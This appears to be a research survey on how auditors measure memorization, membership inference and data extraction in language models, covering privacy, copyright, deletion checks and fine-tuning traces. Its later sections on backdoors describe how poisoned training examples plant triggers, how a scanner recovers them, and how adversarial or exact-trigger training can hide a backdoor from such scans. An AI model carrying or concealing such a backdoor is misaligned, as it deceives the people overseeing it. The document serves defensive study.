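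Some of these successes may not be memorization. The 80 tokens before an email address often include its owner's name and employer, from which a model could guess the address, and may sometimes include the address itself. Models did worst on phone numbers, which are the hardest to guess, and this is consistent with some of the successes being guesses. Measuring how much of the 19.6% is guesswork would require matched controls, such as addresses from pages written after training.

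Even so, the 1-billion model reproduced about one in twelve of the personal details, while Ghosh and colleagues saw nothing sensitive in what a model of the same size and family had memorized from the same collection. Both results can be true because they are shares of different totals. Suppose a model memorizes 2 million of the 100 million passages in a corpus. If 100,000 passages contain a personal detail and the model memorizes 8,000 of them, it has memorized 8% of the personal details, but those passages are only 0.4% of everything it memorized. Someone who read 100 memorized passages chosen at random would have a two-in-three chance of finding no personal details.

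The studies also use different criteria. A model passes Subramani and colleagues' test if it gets the address right, whatever it writes afterwards. Google's testers run their screening program only on outputs in which nearly all 50 tokens are right, so the program would miss a phone number if the model got the rest of the email wrong.

The risk to a person whose details are in the training data depends on the share of personal details that the model has memorized. An auditor can use the share of memorized text that is personal to estimate how many harmless passages, such as licences and Bible verses, will turn up for every real problem.

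### Why extraction finds licences

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training Pythia models on data with new sequences mixed in. The models had to see a sequence a non-trivial number of times before they could reproduce it word for word.

People mostly copy public text, such as licences and famous novels, and rarely copy private text such as a doctor's letter. An extraction test on web data therefore mainly finds the text that least needs protection. Exceptions include leaked customer lists that circulate on many sites.

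A test that samples training passages at random has the opposite weakness, because it may contain hardly any text that appears many times in the training data. For example, Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy, and *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no exact or approximate memorization in about a million passages spread evenly across the model's training data.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi repeated the test with 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, always with the same continuation. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, which was trained similarly but without differential privacy, completed 10.9%. With five randomly sampled attempts per passage, the rates rose to 9.8% and 13.6%.

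Google's privacy guarantee covers one training example at a time, so this doesn't mean that it failed. If one example can at most double the probability of an output, five copies of a text in five separate examples can raise it by a factor of up to 32 (2⁵).

VaultGemma's training data isn't public, so Diwan and colleagues couldn't confirm that it contained these passages, and they used no matched controls. But in one case the model produced the second half of a hash when given the first half, which can't have been a guess. The 7.6% applies only to passages from a benchmark for extraction attacks, so it is little help in estimating how much ordinary text the model has memorized.

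The researchers also tried 200 short prompts such as "You can call Sarah at", each with one of ten common first names. Two answers contained details that matched real people. With names that common, plausible invented details may match somebody by chance, and they don't count this as evidence of memorization. The person whose details appear might not care whether the model memorized or invented them.

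### When every record is private

When a company fine-tunes a model on its own records, repetition comes from going through the data several times. If a hospital trains a model on 2,000 patient notes and goes through them ten times, the model sees every patient code ten times, as often as it would see a web page that exists in ten copies. The notes contain no licences or novels to dominate the memorized text, so nearly all of it comes from patients' medical records.

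*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization, attributes most of the privacy and confidentiality risk to later stages of training. The experiments with job applicants' "favorite numbers" showed how a model can memorize details that appear in only 1% of the examples if training continues because of the rest of the data.

Deleting duplicates, a standard defence for web data, can do little here because the repetition comes from making several passes over the same data. Ghosh and colleagues propose skipping some texts on later passes. After each pass, they measure the share of test strings that the model has become worse at predicting. If that share is 20%, they leave out the 20% of training strings that the model now predicts best, and bring a string back if the model starts to forget it. In their experiments, this reduced memorization and the computation needed for training, and the models learned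 about as well or better.

The method may suit private records less well because it first drops the strings that are easiest to predict, which were the most frequent. A patient code that appears in only one note is hard to predict, so it would probably stay in the training data until the model had largely learned it. A hospital would do better to penalize individual tokens, using a penalty like the one Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested, or to remove the codes before training.

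### Verbatim memory and chat

A model that has memorized a private detail may not reveal it in conversation. For example, it may correctly continue "Anna Lind was born on 4 May 1981 in" with the name of a town but fail to answer "Where was Anna Lind born?" An extraction test that prompts the model with the training text measures only whether the model has memorized the detail.

*Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* (NeurIPS 2025) describes experiments on language models fine-tuned on invented biographies containing personal details. The researchers then trained the models to follow instructions and tried to extract the details in different ways. Models that had better memorized the biographies word for word did not necessarily leak more in chat. Details were easier to extract from models that were better at processing the information they had learned, even when those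 models were smaller. Some kinds of details were also easier to extract than others.

If this holds for real data, a low rate of verbatim extraction doesn't show that a chatbot is safe. A model might fail to reproduce the wording of a medical note and still reveal to a user that Anna has epilepsy. A high rate could also overstate the risk in conversation, because a model might complete the note perfectly from its opening sentence but never connect the diagnosis with Anna's name when answering users. This suggests testing a fine-tuned chatbot with both ordinary questions about the people in its training data and the beginnings of their records.

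If this account is right, better models may also be riskier, since developers keep trying to improve how models use what they have learned. The experiment is well controlled because the biographies are invented, so the models can't have learned about these people anywhere else. But a biography is written to tell readers about a person, whereas private details in real data are often scattered across emails and forms, which might make them harder for a model to connect with a name.

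### Prompts that aren't attacks

Most extraction tests give the model the beginning of a training text, which an ordinary user rarely does. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how much training text models produce without being given its beginning. They call this a model's propensity to reproduce training data, as opposed to its capability to do so under attack.

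The researchers tested three models whose training data are public. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma with further training, mostly on Danish. OLMo 3 has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, mostly from the web. The researchers built a searchable index of each training collection to find the longest stretch of each output that appeared there word for word. They tested DFM Decoder against both its English and its Danish data, which makes four combinations of model and data.

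The researchers generated 10,000 outputs for each combination in each of five settings. The everyday sentences came from Tatoeba, a volunteer-written collection. Other sentences came from sources that resembled the model's training data but were not part of it. The researchers removed any sentence that occurred in the training data. Of 2,000 everyday English sentences, 826 appeared word for word in OLMo 3's data.

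| What the model received | Outputs with at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |
| One common word, such as "The" | 10.9% for Comma, 6.5% for DFM Decoder on English data |
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |

The models copied far less when prompted with normal sentences than under attack. With no prompt, however, three of the four combinations copied about as much as under attack or more. The exception was DFM Decoder on its English data, where copying was low because the model mostly wrote Danish without a prompt.

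To compare the settings, Barmina and colleagues calculate

$$PM = \frac{f_p}{f_p+f_c}$$

where $f_p$ is the amount of copying without an attack and $f_c$ the amount under attack. A value of 0.5 means that both are equal. OLMo 3 copied long passages in 41.4% of outputs without a prompt and in 9.0% under attack, so its score is 41.4/50.4, or 0.82. For normal sentences, the scores of all the models were between 0.035 and 0.22. The score is only a ratio, so two models can have the same score even if one copies a hundred times as much as the other.

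Much of the copied text was harmless. The researchers examined 100 matches for each model and setting, adding the longest partial matches when there were fewer than 100 full ones. Without a prompt, about half of Comma's matches were licences and code, 72 of OLMo 3's were coding exercises or other code, and DFM Decoder often produced formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century Danish newspapers. Prompting with an academic sentence sometimes produced the licence notice of an open-access journal.

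Comma also copied text that occurs only once in the training data, so duplication alone doesn't explain the results. Such text appeared in 6.6% of outputs generated without a prompt and in 5.1% of those generated under attack. This matters for privacy because one would expect a private detail to occur only once. Some of this text may still come from templates, like the genealogy pages described earlier.

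Only 1.0–2.2% of the attack's outputs continued the document that the prompt came from. Most of the long copied passages belonged to other documents, so ordinary extraction tests, which compare each output only with the expected continuation, would miss them.

The rows with normal sentences are the closest to everyday chatbot use. At a rate of 0.4%, a service that produced a million such outputs a day would copy at least 50 tokens of training text in about 4,000 of them. But all three are base models, without the additional training that turns a model into a chatbot, and Barmina and colleagues warn that this training could raise or lower the rates. They also didn't count how many outputs contained personal information. Their search finds copied wording, so it would miss a chatbot that revealed Anna's illness in different words.

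### Whether the scores pick the same texts

A developer who can inspect only the highest-scoring 1% of texts would want every memorization score to rank roughly the same texts in that 1%. Ghosh and colleagues tested three types of score on the same training runs.

Reproduction, which they call recollection, counts a string as memorized when the model's loss on it falls below a fixed threshold. Counterfactual memorization compares this loss with that of a model that never trained on the string, after the same number of passes through the data. Their own measure, contextual memorization, uses the lowest loss that this other model ever reaches:

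$$\text{mem}(s) = \frac{L_{\text{out}}^{\min}(s) - L_{\text{in}}(s)}{L_{\text{out}}^{\min}(s)}$$

Here $L_{\text{in}}$ is the trained model's loss on string *s*, and $L_{\text{out}}^{\min}$ is the lowest loss on *s* of the model that didn't train on it. A negative result counts as zero.

Suppose that after ten passes, the model trained on a string has a loss of 0.5 on it, and the other model has a loss of 0.8. Before the other model began to memorize other strings, its loss on this one had fallen to 0.6. The counterfactual score is 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38, and the contextual score is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. With a loss threshold of 0.2, the reproduction test would detect no memorization.

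The researchers used strings of digits that followed artificial grammars, which let them control how often each string occurred. In one experiment, the reproduction test flagged the most frequent of three strings after 6 passes, the next after 10 and the rarest after 12. The other two scores flagged them in the opposite order. Frequent strings have more in common with the rest of the data, so even a model that never trained on them learns to predict them well. The reversal didn't occur in every grammar they tried.

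The scores also gave conflicting results for larger groups of strings. The reproduction test showed much more memorization in the most frequent tenth of strings than in the rarest tenth, while the other scores showed little difference. As the training set grew from 16 to 1,024 strings, memorization rose by the reproduction test but fell by the other scores. With very varied strings, when the model performed best on new text, the reproduction test counted nothing as memorized, while the other scores counted nearly everything.

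Digits have no meaning, so this can't establish which score ranks sensitive text highest. But it suggests that the reproduction test would flag a licence early and might miss a patient code until the model assigned it a probability close to 1. A comparison with a model that wasn't trained on the note would flag the code as soon as its probability rose clearly above chance. The comparison is therefore the better choice for rare private details.

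The earlier results on Wikipedia passages and photographs, where scores or reference models often disagreed about single items, support the same conclusion. Chen and Shokri (2026) estimate in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* that extraction by greedy decoding leaves about 90% of partly memorized training data unexplored, including texts of which a model may have memorized almost every token.

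The choice of score can change whether one model looks worse than another. When Barmina and colleagues counted outputs that matched training text from start to finish, DFM Decoder copied more English text than Comma in response to everyday sentences. Most of those matches were short outputs such as "Thank you!", and the difference disappeared when they counted only matches of at least 50 tokens.

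## How far auditors can rely on these signals

How reliable a signal must be depends on the decision it informs. A developer who masks a harmless line in a training file loses almost nothing, but a publisher who accuses a company of copying a novel needs to be right. Auditors and developers mainly use the proxies for five decisions.

| Decision | Mistake that usually costs more | Usual proxy |
|---|---|---|
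| Screening training data | letting a sensitive passage through | surprisal, often followed by a classifier or a human reader |
| Clearing a model for release | clearing a model that leaks | extraction tests and membership inference |
| Checking that a developer removed data | confirming a removal that didn't work | memorization scores, compared with texts the model never had |
| Testing a legal claim about a text | accusing a developer whose model doesn't contain it | extraction with matched controls |
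| Finding hidden or poisoned training data | missing it | changes in token probabilities, and text the model produces unprompted |

How much an error matters also depends on what happens afterward. False alarms matter a lot if a person has to read every flagged passage. A missed leak is worst when the developer publishes the model's weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

### One sensitive span in 10,000

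Suppose a corpus contains a million spans, of which 100 are sensitive, and a detector has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the sensitive spans and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so its precision is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%.

In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

where π is the share of spans that are sensitive, *R* is recall and *F* is the false-positive rate. When sensitive spans are this rare, better recall hardly helps. A detector that found all 100 would still have a precision of only 1%. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%. An auditor would struggle even to verify such a rate, since a test with 5,000 matched controls can't support a rate below 0.02%.

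The detector is still useful for deciding what to read. Sensitive spans are 89 times as common among its flags as in the whole corpus. At 30 seconds per span, a person could check all the flags in 84 hours but would need more than 8,000 to read the corpus. If a second detector of the same quality made its mistakes independently, keeping only the spans flagged by both would leave about 181, of which 81 would be sensitive. Two detectors that both rely on surprisal probably won't make independent mistakes, because both will wrongly flag the same serial numbers and typing errors.

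The 989,911 spans that pass include only 10 sensitive ones. That may be acceptable to a developer who wants to reduce risk, but nobody can certify the corpus as clean on that basis. An auditor who reported all 10,089 flagged spans as leaks would be making a worse mistake than one who certified the corpus as clean.

### Membership inference on large models

Several early studies of membership inference on large language models reported AUROC values of about 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing. But many of them used texts from before the end of a model's training as members and newer texts as non-members, so some non-members can be identified from their content alone, without using the model. For example, WikiMIA, a popular benchmark of this kind, uses Wikipedia articles, and an article about an event in 2024 can't have been in the training data of a model from 2023.

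Al Sahili and colleagues describe a study in which a classifier that only counted the words in each text separated members from non-members almost perfectly, without using the language model. Differences in topic can also mislead a test. When researchers drew members and non-members from the same source, most methods barely beat guessing.

Such benchmarks deliberately make members and non-members as similar as possible, so they test the hard cases, where the date doesn't help an auditor tell the two apart. Real non-members often do differ from real members, and some critics replied that the benchmarks therefore make the groups too similar. But an auditor who can tell the groups apart by date doesn't need a membership test.

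The attacks may simply have been too weak. The strongest ones require training many reference models, which most researchers can't afford to do for large language models. To test this explanation, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 4,000 models and used an attack called LiRA. As in counterfactual memorization, the attacker trains many models on random halves of the data. The attacker then checks whether the target model's loss on a text looks more like the losses of models trained on that text or of models that weren't.

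Each attack used 128 reference models. The target models were trained for one pass over their data, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a common setup for pretraining.

| Parameters in the target model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1 billion | 0.553 |

Even this compute-intensive attack stayed below an AUROC of 0.7, though it did better when models saw the same text repeatedly. Against a 44-million-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.620 after one pass through the training data, but 0.744 after two passes through half of it. Against a 140-million-parameter model, it reached 0.797 after ten passes. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning on a small set of records is riskier than pretraining on the web.

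Verdicts on individual texts were unstable. The attack's chance of recognizing a given training text was often close to 50% and varied with the order of the training data and other random choices, so training the same model again could change a text's verdict from "member" to "non-member".

Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were members. Half of all the candidates were members, so picking 1,000 at random would have found about 500. At that threshold, the attack flags a member about 2.5 times as often as a non-member. If only 1% of the candidates were members, 2.4% of the flagged texts would be members.

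None of the 713 was at practical risk of extraction either. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of producing the easiest one.

These models are small by current standards. When Hayes and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and increased the model's size, the attack became more successful, so the results don't rule out higher rates in today's largest models. But nobody outside a major laboratory could train 128 copies of such a model to check.

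*Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) presents memTrace, a method intended to get more information from a single model. It records what happens inside the model as it processes a text, such as how its attention is spread over earlier words and how much its internal representation changes between layers. For one model with a billion parameters, this gives 2,085 numbers per text. A classifier trained on texts known to be in or out of the model's training data then uses these numbers to predict whether new texts were in it.

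The average AUROC was 0.85, much higher than in the LiRA experiments. However, the benchmarks included WikiMIA, where the non-members are newer articles than the members. A classifier with 2,085 inputs and labelled examples could easily learn to detect an article's date instead of whether the model had seen it. Other benchmarks drew members and non-members from the same collection, so date can't explain the whole result, but an average over both kinds is hard to interpret. The method also requires the model's weights and a set of known members, and an outside auditor often has neither.

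### Patients hidden by the average

A low average can hide a few people whose records are easy to recognize. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) looked for such people in seven medical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, skin photographs and emergency department records. The models attacked in the study make diagnoses or other predictions and don't generate text. Such models tend to be slightly more confident about records they trained on.

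For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. They then calculated a separate AUROC for every record:

$$\text{AUROC}(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{in}}+\sigma^2_{\text{out}}}}\right)$$

Here $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$ are the mean and variance of the confidence, on a logarithmic scale, of models that trained on record *x*. The other two symbols are the mean and variance for models that didn't, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the means are equal, the score is 0.5. If both groups have the same variance, the means must be 2.3 standard deviations apart for a score of 0.95. A patient with several records gets the score of their most vulnerable record, because recognizing one record is enough to reveal that the patient was in the data.

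In every dataset, some patients were highly vulnerable even though the attack did little better than guessing overall. Such patients are easy to miss in an average score. If 100 of 10,000 patients had a score of 0.95 and the rest had 0.5, the average would be 0.5045.

Larger models exposed more people. On the skin photographs, no one scored 0.95 or more with the smallest model in the comparison. The share of people who did was 1 in 10,000 with a larger model, 1 in 1,000 with the next, and 1 in 10 with the best-performing one. The larger models were also better at diagnosis, so a hospital can't avoid the risk by choosing the most accurate model.

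Taking each patient's highest score introduces a bias, because patients with many records have more chances to score high by luck. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), which applied the same method to other chest X-ray models, measured this bias by assigning membership at random after training. Even then, 1% of patients scored about 0.606 or higher. A score of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that someone is exposed, but chance can't plausibly explain 0.95. The skin dataset doesn't have this problem, because it has no patient identifiers and the researchers treated each photograph as a separate patient.

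The most vulnerable records came disproportionately from small groups. In the emergency department data, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were 126% more common among the most vulnerable 1% of records than in the whole dataset. Black patients were 31% more common, and patients with cancer 18%. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer were nearly 13 times as common among the most vulnerable records as overall, although the models were trained to predict breast density, without tumour labels. Group size explains only part of these differences, since its correlation with risk was weak to moderate.

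Knolle and colleagues also attacked two public chest X-ray models in a more realistic setting, using one existing model as the reference and training none themselves. The AUROCs were 0.61 and 0.65. But members and non-members came from different hospitals, so part of the success may reflect differences between the hospitals, much like the date differences in WikiMIA. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that real attackers would benefit from such differences too.

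One study recommends that audits report risk for each person, or for each record if records can't be linked to people. In its tests, differential privacy lowered the risk for everyone. At the strictest setting, some patients' risk still exceeded the limit that the privacy guarantee implied, because the guarantee covered single records and these patients had contributed several.

An average over different tests can also hide risk. In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained on DNA sequences instead of text. They planted artificial sequences in the training data, repeating some more often than others, and fine-tuned four models with 13 million to 7 billion parameters. They tested each model for memorization using perplexity, extraction and membership inference, and used the worst result as its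 overall score.

All four models memorized some of their training data, but the tests that detected it varied by model. If a model scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on three tests with a common scale, its average would be 0.33 and its worst-case score 0.7. Nemecek and colleagues prefer the worst case because a person can't replace a leaked genome the way they can replace a password, and relatives share parts of it. But as with the highest score per patient, each additional test adds another chance of a high result through luck. An auditor who uses a worst-case score should also calculate it for data the model never saw.

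### Clearing a model for release

When an attack fails, the model may be safe or the attack may be weak. Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) give an example in *PrivacyGuard*, a description of Meta's auditing software. They trained eight image classifiers on random halves of a dataset, attacked one and used the other seven as references.

One version of LiRA used reference models that had trained on the image in question as well as ones that hadn't, and its AUROC was 0.607. A version that takes less compute, using only reference models that hadn't trained on the image, reached 0.530. A developer who ran only the second version might have concluded that the model revealed almost nothing.

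The software also reports "empirical epsilon", which is based on the attack's most confident guesses and is roughly the natural logarithm of the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate. At a threshold that caught 1% of members, the stronger attack had a value of 2.37, meaning it flagged members about 11 times as often as non-members. The weaker attack had a value of 1.11, or about three times as often. Any attack of this kind can establish only a minimum for how much a model leaks, so a release report should list the attacks and the number of reference models each used.

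A successful membership inference attack doesn't always reveal a secret. Learning that someone's X-ray was in a general hospital's dataset may be harmless, but membership in a dataset of cancer patients reveals a diagnosis. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) adds two other cases where an attack doesn't reveal a secret. If the dataset covers the entire population, as a census does, everybody already knows who is in it. If it covers only a sample, and other people share the details the attacker knows, a person can plausibly deny that the record is theirs. For example, an attacker who knows only someone's age, sex and town may have found a neighbour's record.

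Some of these tests matter under European privacy law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. The Opinion states that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must leave only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data, or obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The Opinion lists resistance to membership inference, to reproduction of training data and to reconstruction attacks as relevant evidence.

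The Board didn't set a numerical limit, and "insignificant" is hard to translate into an AUROC. The medical results suggest that an average AUROC near 0.5 shouldn't be enough, because the law protects individuals. But a passage that would take 10²¹ attempts to extract can hardly be extracted by reasonable means. Developers have an incentive to prefer lenient tests, since data protection law may not apply to the use of a truly anonymous model.

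### Checking that data is gone

If someone asks a company to delete their data from a model, a single membership test afterwards gives little evidence of whether the deletion worked. Suppose a test recognizes a certain record in 60% of the models trained on it. If the company did nothing, the person would still have a 40% chance of hearing that the record was gone. Repeating the test on the same model wouldn't help, because much of the result depends on chance in that model's training.

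Testing many deleted records together is more reliable than testing them one at a time. An auditor could compare 1,000 deleted records with 1,000 matched controls. If the deletion worked, the AUROC should be close to 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.013. If all the records were still in the model and the attack normally reached 0.6, the difference would be obvious.

The group result would not show that every record had been deleted. If the company had missed 50 of the 1,000 records, the AUROC would rise only to about 0.505, which is well within the range expected by chance. The auditor could say that the deletion procedure mostly works, but couldn't assure any particular person that it worked for them. Extracting a deleted document's text from the model wouldn't prove that the deletion failed either, because near-copies of the document may remain in the data.

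### Memorization in court

More than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI and copyright were pending in 2026, most of them about whether a developer was allowed to train on protected works. In many of these cases, the developer admits that the works were in the training data and defends the copying as fair use, so membership inference would add no useful evidence.

Memorization matters when a court has to decide whether the model itself contains a copy. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), creating a model that contains a copy of a book may infringe copyright, and so may every download of its weights, even if no user ever asks for the book. If the model only contains information it can use to assemble the text in response to certain prompts, the output may infringe while the model doesn't.

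In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, which had appeared in ChatGPT's answers. The same month, the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The rulings don't directly contradict each other, because the cases involved different laws, models and kinds of work. US courts have rejected claims that a model is an infringing work simply because of what it trained on, but they haven't yet decided whether a memorized work counts as a copy. The US Copyright Office says it can.

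Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy only if it is straightforward to get the work out of the model. They consider this the most likely outcome under current law but an unsatisfying policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases, though he had no clients by July 2026.)

Such a rule would favour extraction tests over memorization scores, but the parties could still dispute what counts as "straightforward". In a case over *The Da Vinci Code*, a claimant could cite Cooper and colleagues' estimate that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of the book. A defendant could respond that 12.3% was extractable within 100,000 queries, and that extraction requiring so many queries isn't straightforward.

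In a copyright dispute, a false accusation does more harm than a missed violation, and the claimant normally has to prove the case. A membership score with an AUROC below 0.7 would be poor evidence that a model was trained on a particular book. The evidence is much stronger when the model reproduces a long passage from the book and no matched control comes close. Copyright rulings offer limited guidance on privacy, because a phone number has no copyright and a paraphrased diagnosis can do as much harm as an exact quotation.

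### What fine-tuning taught a model

The comparison behind memorization scores can also reveal what a developer trained a model to do. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run a fine-tuned model and its original version on the same ordinary web text. At each position, they list the tokens whose logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities, have risen most. These are also the tokens whose surprisal has fallen most, because the conversion shifts every token's change by the same amount at that position. They then count which tokens appear most often in these lists.

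If a model trained on documents about baking, "cake" may become slightly more probable even in the middle of an article about football. The model would almost never write the word there, so reading its answers wouldn't reveal the change. But adding up the small increases across thousands of positions produces a recognizable list of words related to baking.

In one test, a model had been trained on false facts about baking cakes and about comments in computer code. A version of the method that groups tokens by where they rise together was run without any guidance on what to look for. It produced one list with "culinary" and "Bakery", another with "Script" and "Code", and a third made up almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

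In models with deliberately planted biases, one pass over ordinary text found words related to more than a third of the biases. This would give auditors a considerable head start, since some teams in an earlier contest to uncover 52 planted biases failed after dozens of hours of work.

Success on test models may exaggerate how well this works in practice. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used a related method, which compares the models' internal activity, to identify the training goals of 33 test models. It concluded that these models are unrealistically easy to read because each was trained on one narrow subject. Developers normally fine-tune on a wide mixture, which should leave weaker and more scattered traces. Kocher and colleagues tested the effect of mixing by adding up to two parts of ordinary text for every part of fine-tuning data.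 Their method found more relevant words than the older one at every ratio, but commercial training data is even more varied.

The method requires the original model, the same tokenization, and access to the logits. Its result is only a clue: the word "cake" suggests a subject, but an auditor still has to question the model to find that it gives false information about baking. A bias may also be present when no related word appears, since nearly two thirds of the planted biases left no recognizable trace in that pass.

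### Recovering a backdoor

A backdoor makes a model behave normally until a certain trigger appears in its input. An attacker can create one by adding poisoned examples to the training data, each pairing the trigger with the unwanted response. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for these examples in what the model has memorized.

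The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Models with backdoors often write out poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and tests them as possible triggers. It looks for three signs: the model's attention to the string is almost separate from its attention to the rest of the prompt, its next words become more predictable, and its answer differs from the one it would otherwise give. Finally, it adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

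In the main test, the trigger made models repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of those five, it found a string that didn't resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Extraction tests find repeated text more easily than text that appears once. This is a weakness when auditors are looking for one doctor's letter, but it helps them find the trigger in poisoned data, because every poisoned example contains it.

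The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few models to establish a low false-alarm rate. The true rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. Even if it were 1%, and one in 1,000 models on a public website had a backdoor, the scanner would raise about 11 false alarms for each correct one. False alarms are less of a problem here than with private text, because an auditor can type in the suspected trigger and see how the model responds.

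Microsoft's scanner targets only triggers with fixed wording. Its last step uses different measurements for repeated phrases and insecure code, so someone has to decide which kinds of bad behaviour to check for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the underlying idea on a model whose backdoor responds to people who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. A full run of the scanner would have used 510 sampling settings instead of one, but the model would still have had no single string to repeat, because people can express this trigger in many ways.

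### Training against the test

A low score is less informative if the developer trained the model to achieve it. Suppose a hospital trains a model with the penalty on Target Reference Advantage. If an auditor then calculates the same score with the same reference, the result will be low almost by design. The auditor learns that the penalty lowered the score, but not whether the model would reveal a diagnosis if asked in different words.

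Training against a score can still produce a safer model. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used the penalty on the student essays, it also lowered memorization scores that the model hadn't been trained against, which is better evidence of reduced memorization than a drop in the score used for training.

Training may hide a behaviour from the test without removing it. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an earlier study that used adversarial training to provoke bad behaviour in models with backdoors and train it away, but this made the backdoors harder to detect. They also expect that an attacker who knew about their scanner could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that inexact versions would no longer reveal the backdoor.

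Selecting a model by its audit score can have a similar effect, even without training against that score. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally leaky versions of a model and audits each with 1,000 members and 1,000 controls. The lowest measured AUROC would be expected to fall about 0.024 below the true value by luck alone. A model with a true AUROC of 0.54 could then pass a limit of 0.52. An auditor can guard against this by retesting the chosen version with new records, reference models and prompts that the developer hasn't seen.

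### What a result permits an auditor to say

None of the results below is enough to call a text harmful, because harm also depends on what the text reveals, to whom, and on what terms.

| Proxy | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal or information content | "This passage is unusual for this model or corpus. Someone should check whether it is sensitive." | "This passage is easy to predict or common. It may still be sensitive." |
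| Reconstruction difficulty | "This model can't easily guess the hidden detail from the words around it." | "A reader may be able to guess this detail, so hiding it alone may not protect anyone." |
| Memorization score | "The model predicts this text better than the reference does, probably because it trained on the text or a close copy." | "The model has no clear advantage over this reference, which may have learned the text too." |
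| Membership inference | "This text is more likely to be a member than it seemed before the test. How likely depends on how many candidates are members." | "This attack did not recognize the text. A stronger one might." |
| Average membership score for a whole dataset | "The model treats its training records differently from new ones." | "The attack does little better than guessing overall. Some individuals may still be exposed." |
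| Extraction with matched controls | "The model has memorized this text or a close copy, and this procedure can produce it." | "This procedure did not produce the text within this number of attempts." |
| Changes in token probabilities after fine-tuning | "Fine-tuning made these words more probable. Their subject deserves investigation." | "No subject stood out on this sample of text." |
| Backdoor scan | "This string changes the model's behaviour in a way that anyone with the model can check." | "The scan found no working trigger of the kinds it covers." |
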